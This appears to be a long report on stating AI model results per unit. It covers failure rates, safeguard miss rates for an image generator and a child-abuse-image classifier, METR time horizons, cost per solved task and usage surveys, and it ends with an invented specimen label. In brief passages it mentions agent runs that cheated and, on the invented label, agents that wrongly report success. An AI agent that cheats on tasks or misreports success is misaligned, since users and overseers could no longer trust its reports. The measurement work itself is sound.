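For a given average failure rate, the chance of at least one failure over repeated attempts is highest when every prompt is equally risky. If failures are concentrated on a few prompts, many repeats fail on prompts that have already failed. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on that chance for identical, independent repeats. The limit does not hold for a person who uses each answer to change the next request.

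A card that gives a result "at 100 attempts" also has to specify whether the tester repeated one prompt, drew new ones or adapted each one to the last answer. If the 100 prompts are different and chosen at random, the chance of at least one failure is 63% for each of the three models.

All three models fail 1% of the time on average, but testers can distinguish them by running each prompt at least twice. If testers run 10,000 prompts twice each, the model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt should fail both times on about one prompt. The model that fails 10% of the time on a tenth of prompts should fail both times on about ten, and the model that always fails on 1% of prompts should fail both times on about 100.

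### What an image generator's system card counts

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much a failure rate depends on the choice of occasion. OpenAI tested its image generator with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus decided whether it was a violation. OpenAI has one safeguard that examines the prompt and another that examines the images, and it then checked how many violations they would have caught.

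| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Of those, missed by both safeguards | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, per 100 rule-breaking images | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Missed, per 100 images generated | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Thinking mode's failure rate is three times that of instant mode when calculated per rule-breaking image, but marginally lower when calculated per image generated. The first rate measures how well the safeguards catch violations. The second measures the whole product, so it also reflects that thinking mode produces far fewer violations to begin with. OpenAI trained that mode to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture, so the remaining violations may be the hardest to catch. The second rate is more useful to a buyer comparing products, while an engineer working on the safeguards needs the first.

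OpenAI warns that the test prompts don't represent what people normally ask for, so neither rate is a rate per 1,000 ordinary uses. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and the others never caused a violation, instant mode would let through about nine forbidden images per million ordinary prompts, instead of nine per 1,000 as in the test. The one-in-1,000 share is invented, but a developer could estimate the real share from its own traffic and publish it beside the test result.

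Thinking mode has more images because its first run through the 3,112 prompts produced too few violations to measure the safeguards well, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again and pooled the results. The pooled rate doesn't measure the effect of repeated attempts, since the 58 missed images could have come from 58 different prompts or from a much smaller number that failed repeatedly. If no prompt ran more than three times, the missed images came from at least 20 prompts, so between 0.6% and 1.9% of prompts produced at least one. OpenAI could replace this range with an exact figure by reporting results per prompt, which would require no further testing.

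The same table allows a check on independence. In instant mode, the image safeguard missed 87 of the 685 violations and the prompt safeguard missed 156. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 20:

$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

The actual number was 27, a third more than expected, so the two safeguards tended somewhat to miss the same images. In thinking mode, the expected number is 56 and the actual number is 58, which is almost the same. Developers should therefore measure the combined miss rate, as OpenAI did, instead of multiplying the rates of separate safeguards.

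### A classifier with a natural unit

Failure rates work better for a model with one narrow job. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that flags images that may be child sexual abuse material, including images nobody has identified before, for trained people to review. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for such a tool. ROOST has a stake in the classifier, because its free review software has offered it since the day of its release.

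For a classifier that flags abusive images, the obvious unit is one image, as it was for the smile detector in the first model-card paper. The classifier can miss an abusive image or wrongly flag an innocent one (a false positive). Each error can happen with only one kind of image, so misses should be counted per abusive image and false positives per innocent image. Abusive images are rare on most services, so a classifier that never flagged anything would still score very well on a single figure for errors per 1,000 images.

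Reviewers mostly care about a third rate, precision, the share of flags that prove right. As with the sepsis alarms, it depends on the base rate, here how common abusive images are. Take a hypothetical classifier that finds 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. This is what it would do with a million images:

| Share of images that are abusive | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
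|---|---|---|---|
| Half, as in a balanced test set | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The classifier is the same in every row. In the last row, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, and a service that expected the test set's precision would be unprepared for that. The danger is greatest if the service closes accounts without human review. ROOST notes that OpenAI's card explains why precision can differ greatly between a test set and live traffic. A buyer needs to know this before setting the threshold for a flag.

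OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Finding about as many with 52% of the flags would make each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which matches OpenAI's "about twice". This kind of comparison doesn't require knowing the total number of abusive images, which is unknown in live traffic because nobody reviews everything the tools leave unflagged. However, a small service can't use it to predict how many flags it will get.

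Early users of the classifier reported three more results. At one company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. A third found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These figures can't be ranked or averaged because they measure different things. The 72% is a precision, the 90% is the share of abusive material found, and the ban rate depends on the company's own rules as well as on the classifier. The difference between 72% and one in four is therefore not evidence that the classifier worked worse at the second company.

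An average failure rate can hide large differences between groups, even when the unit is obvious. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 387 per 1,000 of these images, two and a half to four times the 97 to 155 per 1,000 it missed for the other groups. The figures come from a test set that may not match the images in circulation, and the tags are estimates, but the gap is too large to leave out of any label for this classifier. The results were also weaker for images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested video.

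Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model-card paper, co-wrote the article. She and her co-authors credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and expect the company to investigate the causes. Since no rival publishes a comparable card, nobody knows whether other classifiers do better. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers". The first developer to publish a bad number looks worse than competitors who publish nothing. A law requiring all developers to publish would remove that disadvantage.

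Rival tools may also fail on different images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some combine a nudity detector with an age estimator instead of being trained on confirmed abuse material. Such a tool can miss abuse when the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. Two tools with the same overall miss rate could therefore suit different services, and a common label would need separate rates for a few kinds of image.

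### What the denominator has to specify

"Failures per 1,000 uses" makes sense on a label when the uses are similar and countable, the test resembles the reader's own use, and failures are common enough to measure. A classifier on a particular service can meet these conditions, and so can a tool that drafts one type of hospital summary. A chat assistant as a whole can't, because its uses range from spelling questions to medical advice, but its developer could publish a separate rate for each of several defined uses.

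Such a line would have to specify five things about its denominator:

1. The occasion, such as an answer, a conversation, an image or a hospital stay.
2. Which occasions count, because all images and rule-breaking images give different rates.
3. Where the occasions came from: live traffic, a sample meant to resemble it, or prompts written to cause failures.
4. The number of attempts on each occasion, and whether they repeated the same prompt.
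5. Whether the count comes before or after safeguards such as filters and human review.

The numerator, the count of errors, needs to be defined as carefully as the denominator. "Severe hallucination" could mean only a wrong drug dose, or it could mean any error a doctor would want to correct, and changing the definition could change the rate more than improving the model would. In a long task, one mistake may or may not ruin the result, so errors per step can't replace the share of tasks that succeed.

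### Zero failures and severe harms

Very low rates are hard to verify. If a tester checks $n$ independent occasions and finds no failure, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Passing all of 100 tests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and passing all of 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. The shortcut overestimates the upper limit for very small samples, where the exact formula is better. On MIT's ImpactBench, each model has six conversations per metric. Even if those conversations were independent, passing all six would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

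To support Pieces' advertised limit in this way, reviewers would have to check 300,000 occasions without finding a severe error. If each occasion is a summary and a doctor needs five minutes to compare it with the patient's record, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. If the reviewers found one severe error, they would have to check about 474,000 summaries in total. Automated checking would be much faster, but the result would then also depend on how often the checker overlooks an error. The amount of checking required doesn't show that Pieces' figure was wrong.

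A label could print the upper bound alongside the zero: "0 severe errors in 30,000 summaries, each drafted once and checked by a doctor; upper bound 10 per 100,000". To report a smaller bound, a developer would have to run more tests. Printing the bound would also avoid the misleading zeros that rounding allows on US food labels.

Severe failures need their own line because a more dangerous product can have a lower combined error rate. Suppose one hospital tool makes ten spelling mistakes per 1,000 summaries, while another makes five spelling mistakes and gets one drug dose wrong in the same number. The second tool makes fewer errors in total, six rather than ten, but a sensible hospital would choose the first. Weighting errors by severity would help only if buyers agreed on how many spelling mistakes equal one wrong dose.

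The chance of a failure also depends on how many answers a model gives. A severe error that occurs once in a million answers would probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but a service that gives three million answers a day would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one every day. A small clinic with 3,000 answers a year would have a 0.3% chance of seeing one in that year. The clinic can use the rate per answer directly, but a regulator responsible for the whole population needs the expected number of failures across all users.

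A failure rate per 1,000 ordinary uses, even a perfect one, doesn't measure the risk of deliberate misuse. The people most likely to cause serious harm choose their prompts and can keep trying, so the risk depends on whether a determined person can get the harmful output at all, and with how much effort. OpenAI treated biological risk separately in its image-generator card. After an expert found that a few of the generated images might help a novice with dangerous biological work, OpenAI set its safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology. It then tested its safety monitor on 772 images in this category, but described the results only as comparable to those of its text systems, without giving a rate.

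A separate line for such harms could state how many skilled testers tried, for how long, whether the safeguards were on, and how many succeeded. Food labels treat allergens similarly. A biscuit packet must list any peanuts, however small the amount, because an average per 100 grams is no use to someone with an allergy.

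## Capability scores: task length and computing budget

Capability is the hardest property of a model to state per unit, because it isn't proportional to the quantity used. A model that writes twice as many tokens doesn't solve problems that are twice as hard, just as two high jumpers who can each clear 1.5 metres can't clear 3 metres together. A larger budget, meaning the tokens, money or time a model may use on one task, usually raises its score up to a point, but some tasks stay unsolved at any budget.

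Benchmark scores are also poorly suited to per-unit figures because a percentage point, unlike a gram, isn't a fixed amount. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark results can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A rise from 30% to 60% might mean that a model has learned one common trick, or that it can now do work nobody could delegate before.

### The score-per-dollar trap

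Suppose model A solves 60% of a set of tasks at $1 a task, and model B solves 30% of them at $0.30 a task. Per dollar, A scores 60 points and B scores 100, which is equivalent to $1.67 per solved task for A and $1.00 for B. B costs less per solved task, but it may never solve the additional tasks that A can.

A buyer could spend the savings on more attempts, since three attempts with B cost $0.90, less than one with A. If every attempt at every task had an independent 30% chance of success, the repeated-attempt formula would give B a 66% success rate, higher than A's. But if B always solves the same 30 tasks in every 100, more attempts will not raise its success rate above 30%.

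Real models fall in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Retries could therefore raise its score on these tasks from roughly half to about two-thirds. METR normally runs each task only six times, so the agent might still solve a few of the "never" tasks with many more attempts.

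Combining the two models doesn't help here either. If the buyer tries B on 100 tasks and sends the 70 failures to A, the bill is $30 for B plus $70 for A. Assuming A can solve everything B can, the buyer gets 60 solved tasks for $100, the same as using A alone. The buyer also needs a reliable way to spot B's failures.

The better choice depends on what a solved task is worth. If that value is $V$ dollars, A is the better buy when

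$$0.6V - 1 > 0.3V - 0.3, \quad\text{or}\quad V > 2.33$$

B is slightly better for tasks worth $2, but for tasks worth $10, A returns $5.00 a task after costs and B returns $2.70. A model card can't list the value of a task, $V$, because it differs from buyer to buyer, so the card has to give the score and the cost separately.

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) comes close to the trap with a measure called "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". Part of it is the cost per successful task, which is the full cost of the work divided by the number of tasks that met a quality bar. The full cost includes employees' time, review, retries and rework, and including these can correct the ranking. If a person has to finish each failed task for $20, completing 100 tasks costs $900 with A and $1,430 with B. If the company abandons the failed tasks, B still looks cheaper. The scorecard includes a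 separate question about how much useful work gets done, but a reader who sees only the ratio misses that.

In the same article, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on DeepSWE, a test of long engineering tasks, and Claude Fable 5 scored 69.9%. Sol's estimated cost was also 36.2% lower, so buyers can compare the two without a ratio. They need a ratio only when the better model costs more, which is also when a ratio can mislead them.

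### How METR measures task length

METR's best-known measure leaves cost out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time skilled people need, not the time the model takes. METR works it out in four steps:

1. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks METR has to use an expert's estimate instead.
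2. An agent built on the model attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time.
3. Reviewers look for runs that cheated and check whether the token limit was too tight.
4. A curve fitted to the results predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic, and METR fits it to the logarithm of task length, so each doubling counts as one equal step. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

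$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Both of these hypothetical models have a 50% horizon of eight hours:

| Success rate | Gradual curve ($\beta = 1$) | Steep curve ($\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 53 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 48 minutes |

A model with a reported time horizon of eight hours can therefore be dependable only on five-minute tasks. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and could be distorted by a few broken ones. A 50% success rate may be enough for a buyer who can easily check the work, but someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised needs a much higher rate, and therefore much shorter tasks.

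Unlike most capability scores, the horizon has a unit that readers understand, but hours of task length don't add up as grams do. METR points out that a model that solves 1,000 one-hour maths problems has done a one-hour task 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. The horizon is closer to a limit, like the maximum load posted in a lift, than to the amounts on a nutrition label.

The time horizon is also easy to misread as how long an agent can work alone. It measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The contractors also came to each task with little background, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share the chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's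 office work. But according to METR's own page, its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier work.

### When the tasks run out

To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and it has too few tasks that strong models can't do. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

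The interval is lopsided because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results gave little indication of where its limit was. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to the small number of long tasks. It also criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of the interval and so hiding how far ahead the model might have been.

METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The revision moved the estimates for individual models by between −57% and +55%, mostly because the tasks had changed. A model card that gives a time horizon therefore has to name the version of the test.

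METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger suite nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that can be checked. METR based that judgement mainly on a single task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. The judgement may well be right, but a reader can't place it on the same scale as earlier time-horizon estimates.

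Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that AI R&D capabilities are becoming harder to measure in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that puts the task length for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leading horizon grows about tenfold in a year, and the old interval for Opus 4.6 would span more than a year of progress.

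Task length is also a less reliable unit for longer tasks. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and some of them may not finish, so the longest tasks are the most likely to have lengths that are estimated rather than measured.

The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the idea to a different set of machine-learning problems:

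| Model | METR's tasks | WeirdML's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 37.7 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is six times as long on the second set. Horizons grow at much more similar rates, doubling about every five months on WeirdML and about every seven on METR's original chart. Time horizons therefore seem better for tracking progress on one set of tasks than for stating how long a job a model can do in general. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

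### Fixing the score and comparing the cost

Another way to avoid the problem with score-per-dollar figures is to fix the score and report the cost of reaching it. Dollars have equal steps and a true zero, which benchmark points lack, so it is meaningful to say that one cost is ten times another.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Per 1,000 questions, the cost fell from $300 to $0.40.

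Costs fell by an average of 13-fold a year across the benchmarks. They fell faster on maths (16- to 19-fold) than on games (7- to 10-fold). The decline also slowed over time, from 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition removes it.

Other estimates differ even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the price of tokens at constant performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of maths problems, but only about threefold on AIME 2024, a harder set. A statement that a model is "ten times cheaper for the same capability" therefore needs a named test and score.

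The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how much each model costs per task on the company's own tests. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses those costs to estimate that a given level of performance became about 30 times cheaper in a year, more than twice Epoch's average rate. As with energy, a figure per task is more useful than one per token, but it needs to appear beside the model's score.

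All these figures use the price customers pay, which can change for business reasons. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented under the Epoch article that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. This doesn't matter to someone buying this month, but a model card should date every price because someone may read it two years later.

With a single fixed score, a model that never reaches the score has no entry, and one that far exceeds it gets no credit for doing so. A card would need two or three target scores for the cost line to cover both the weakest and the strongest models.

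METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses people's time as the budget. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after roughly 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the comparison is in hours, readers don't have to decide whether a script that runs 20% faster shows 20% more capability. The study was a pilot on one task, and another task could easily give a different ratio.

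### Success rates on real work

Benchmarks consist of tasks that testers chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead estimates how often agents complete the work that the company's own researchers give them, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
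|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Task type can matter as much as task length, so a label that gave only task length would be incomplete.

The growth over time is harder to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, and such a change can move the average. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, with serving code making up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% although no agent has improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide real progress.

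The rates are also far lower than METR's chart might suggest. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The curve rests on only two points, and OpenAI's agents may use several models, but two hours is still far short of a work week. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap, since METR's are self-contained and a computer can check the results, while a researcher's request may depend on last month's experiments.

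The success rate also depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in an earlier OpenAI study, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Counting those as successes would more than double the unaided rate.

OpenAI's figures also leave out the computing budget. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The success rates probably combine runs that used very different amounts of computing, so another company couldn't reproduce the conditions even if it had the same tasks.

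### How much effort changes the result

Reasoning effort can greatly change a model's time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra without its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It estimated that the 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which used only maths. With reasoning and tools, the reported horizon is about a work week. If a work week is 40 hours, that is 80 times as long as a 30-minute horizon, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the two results come from different tasks. A card that gave GPT-6 Astra's horizon without the effort setting could be describing either result.

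More effort isn't always better. Claude Fable 5, for example, did worse on Vending-Bench at "max" effort. The scoring rule matters too. METR found in follow-up work that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do. A maintainer might reject code that passes every test.

METR tries to give the model enough tokens that the budget doesn't limit its score, and staff check this after the runs. The time horizon therefore approximates what the model can do without a spending limit, which is more useful to a regulator worried about a well-funded attacker than to a small company with $1 to spend on each task.

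### One headline number or several budgets

People can remember a single number and follow it from one model to the next. METR's chart has reached readers who will never open a system card. A prescribed number is also harder to manipulate than a set of results from which a developer can choose the best to advertise.

One number is a poor summary of a model's very uneven abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. METR's November update found similar unevenness. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety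 and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing profiles of such strengths and weaknesses, partly for safety reasons.

A single number also hides what happens when the budget changes. These two models are invented, but any two models whose curves cross would behave in the same way:

| Budget per task | Model C solves | Model D solves |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 30% | 10% |
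| $1 | 42% | 40% |
| $10 | 45% | 70% |

At $1 the two are nearly tied. C suits someone with thousands of simple jobs, and D suits someone with a few difficult ones. C has almost reached its ceiling, so spending a further $90 per task would probably raise its score very little. Score per dollar does not show this. For C alone, it falls from 300 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 at the largest, a 67-fold change in a figure that is supposed to describe the model.

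One round of testing can cover all three budgets. If testers record how much each run had cost by the time the agent finished, they can use the $10 runs to fill in the rows for the smaller budgets. Those scores are approximate, because an agent told it has ten cents may plan differently from one told it has ten dollars. A few extra runs at the smaller budgets would show how much this changes them.

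Tokens are a stable unit for the budget over time, but one model's tokens can cost far more than another's. Running time depends on the servers, which is why METR doesn't report exact times. Buyers compare dollars, but prices fall so quickly that a $1 result from last year isn't comparable to one from today. The best compromise is probably to set the limit in dollars at list prices on a stated date and print the average number of tokens beside it.

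For a model card, a few points on the curve are worth the extra space. A single number is better for a chart of progress, where one organisation tests every model on the same tasks. If a card must have a headline number, it should be the result at one prescribed budget, with the results at other budgets directly below.

### What a capability line must state

Fixing the test, tools, prompt and scoring rule is necessary for any result. A capability line also has to state:

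1. the type of task and its length in human time, with a note if that length is an estimate;
2. the budget per task, the date of the prices, and the share of runs that hit the limit;
3. the success rate, or for a time horizon the lengths at both 50% and 80%;
4. whether people helped, and how many attempts the model had;
5. the confidence interval, and whether the test still includes enough tasks that the model fails;
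6. the share of tasks that the model never solved, even at the largest budget.

The share of runs that hit the budget limit shows whether a larger budget might have raised the score. If 40% of runs stopped because the budget ran out, the score partly measures the budget. If only 2% did, most runs ended because the model finished the task or stopped trying. The share of tasks the model never solved is also useful to a buyer, because score per dollar doesn't show it.

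A line for model D might read: "Software tasks of four to eight hours, October 2026 prices, no human help: 10% solved at $0.10, 40% at $1, 70% at $10 (95% interval 64% to 76%). 4% of runs reached the $10 limit. 22% of tasks were not solved in any of six attempts."

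## A serving size for AI: reference uses and a specimen label

Food regulators derive serving sizes from surveys of what people eat, so a serving size for AI would need a survey of what people do with models. Developers have published several such surveys since 2025. Use varies far too much for a single serving size, but a short list of reference uses could cover much of it. A reference use is a fully specified task that represents a common way of using a model.

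### What the usage surveys count

The largest survey covers ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that software classified 1.5 million conversations in a 2025 study without any researcher reading them. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes the sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked for work such as a draft or a plan, and 11% were mostly personal reflection or play. OpenAI now updates its usage figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026.

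The regular figures leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. Fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but it produced 16.5% of all the tokens that models wrote for individual users. The average Codex user therefore got at least 20 times as many tokens from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT.

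For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations with Claude every day and sorted them by what they produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. The report gives token use only relative to the median conversation, so readers can't calculate actual amounts. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives actual amounts, based on records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. By November 2025, the average request contained over 6,000 tokens of input and produced about 400 of output. But an agent may send dozens of requests to finish one task, so these averages don't show how many tokens a task uses.

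Two studies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come closer to measuring whole tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. A typical session had about four prompts, and each led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long the agent worked before it stopped.

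The gap between ordinary and heavy use is wide on most of these measures:

| Measure | Ordinary use | Heavy use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time per prompt, Claude Code (Anthropic) | 45 seconds (median) | Over 45 minutes (99.9th percentile) | 60 |
| Agent hours per OpenAI employee per day (Johnston and colleagues) | 2.5 (median) | About 71, with several agents at once (99th percentile) | 28 |
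| Tokens per work conversation with Claude, median = 1 (Anthropic) | 0.2 (an explanation) | Over 3 (building an app) | 15 |
| Input tokens per request (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 6,000 (mean of all requests) | Over 20,000 (coding) | 3 |

None of these sources gives the number of tokens per finished task for each kind of task and across all products, which is the figure most needed to set a serving size.

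### Why one serving is not enough

The FDA considers the mean, median and mode, which are presumably close together for soup but can describe different activities for AI. Johnston and colleagues found that the average engineer at OpenAI's business customers got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but that Codex produced 88.3% of the engineers' combined tokens. A serving based on the average engineer would be mostly chat, while one based on the average token would be an agent run.

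A prompt is not a useful serving size because the amount of work it covers varies. According to Anthropic's June report, the median chat in which people used Claude to write a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. The amount of work per prompt also depends on the user. In Anthropic's coding study, a novice's prompt typically led to about 600 words of output and an expert's to 3,200.

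Even the same job can take very different amounts of computing. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote logical rules for answering questions about images, either in one reply or as agents given up to an hour. In the six model-dataset combinations with figures for both methods, the agents used 38 to 206 times as many tokens. A per-answer figure for one method would be useless to someone using the other.

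A list of common subjects would be no better, because the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up only 19% of its traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a March report by Anthropic (2026). Reference uses should therefore differ mainly in the size of the job and the tools it needs, and the tasks within each use can cover a fixed mix of subjects.

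### Four reference uses

Four uses would cover the range reasonably well:

| Reference use | Standard task | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Answer a question of about 150 words, without tools | Asking is the most common use of ChatGPT |
| Document | Read about 30,000 words and answer ten questions about them | Much office work starts from long material, and input per request has grown fourfold |
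| One-hour task | As an agent, finish work that takes a skilled person an hour | 70.2% of sampled Codex users set a task of at least that length in May 2026 |
| One-day task | As an agent, finish work that takes a skilled person eight hours | 25.6% of them set a task of at least that length, up from 2.1% in December 2025 |

The percentages in the last two rows come from Johnston and colleagues and describe only Codex users. They are approximate, because a classifier estimated how long each task would take a person from the text of the request. Since fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex, at most about 1 in 400 individual users set a one-day task. The one-day task is on the list, although it is rare, because such tasks use a lot of computing and because an agent working unsupervised can do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat.

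Each definition specifies the task but not the number of output tokens, so a model that writes more than it needs to will show higher energy use and cost. The standard also has to name the agent software. In its June report, Anthropic found that the same model, Sonnet, worked with more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat.

Each reference use would need a set of tasks, because results from a single task would be too erratic. Workable sizes might be 1,000 questions, 1,000 documents, 300 one-hour tasks and 100 one-day tasks.

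### A specimen label

The model below, its test results and its prices are invented. The token counts behind the agent columns roughly match those in the agent runs from the study of logical rules.

Example-1 (version of 3 November 2026) was tested at default reasoning effort with Example Agent 2.4. Prices are as of 1 December 2026. Amounts and errors were measured with a $10 limit per task.

| | Question | Document | One-hour task | One-day task |
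|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, kWh per 1,000 uses | 0.88 | 18 | 72 | 960 |
| Price per 1,000 uses | $4.40 | $90 | $360 | $4,800 |
| Solved with a $1 limit per task | 94% | 88% | 66% | 12% |
| Solved with a $10 limit per task | 94% | 88% | 70% | 40% |
| Never solved in six attempts | 2% | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Answers with a serious false statement, per 1,000 uses | 8 | 25 | – | – |
| Runs that wrongly reported success, per 1,000 uses | – | – | 30 | 90 |

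| Per million tokens | Electricity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 2 kWh | $10 |
| Read for the first time | 0.4 kWh | $2 |
| Read again from a cache | 0.04 kWh | $0.20 |

Warnings:

- Biological weapons: 2 of 40 skilled testers obtained prohibited help within 20 hours, with safeguards on.
- Cyberattacks: the model exceeds the developer's own threshold for extra safeguards.
- The agent can delete files and send payments. It asks first only if the customer turns approval on.

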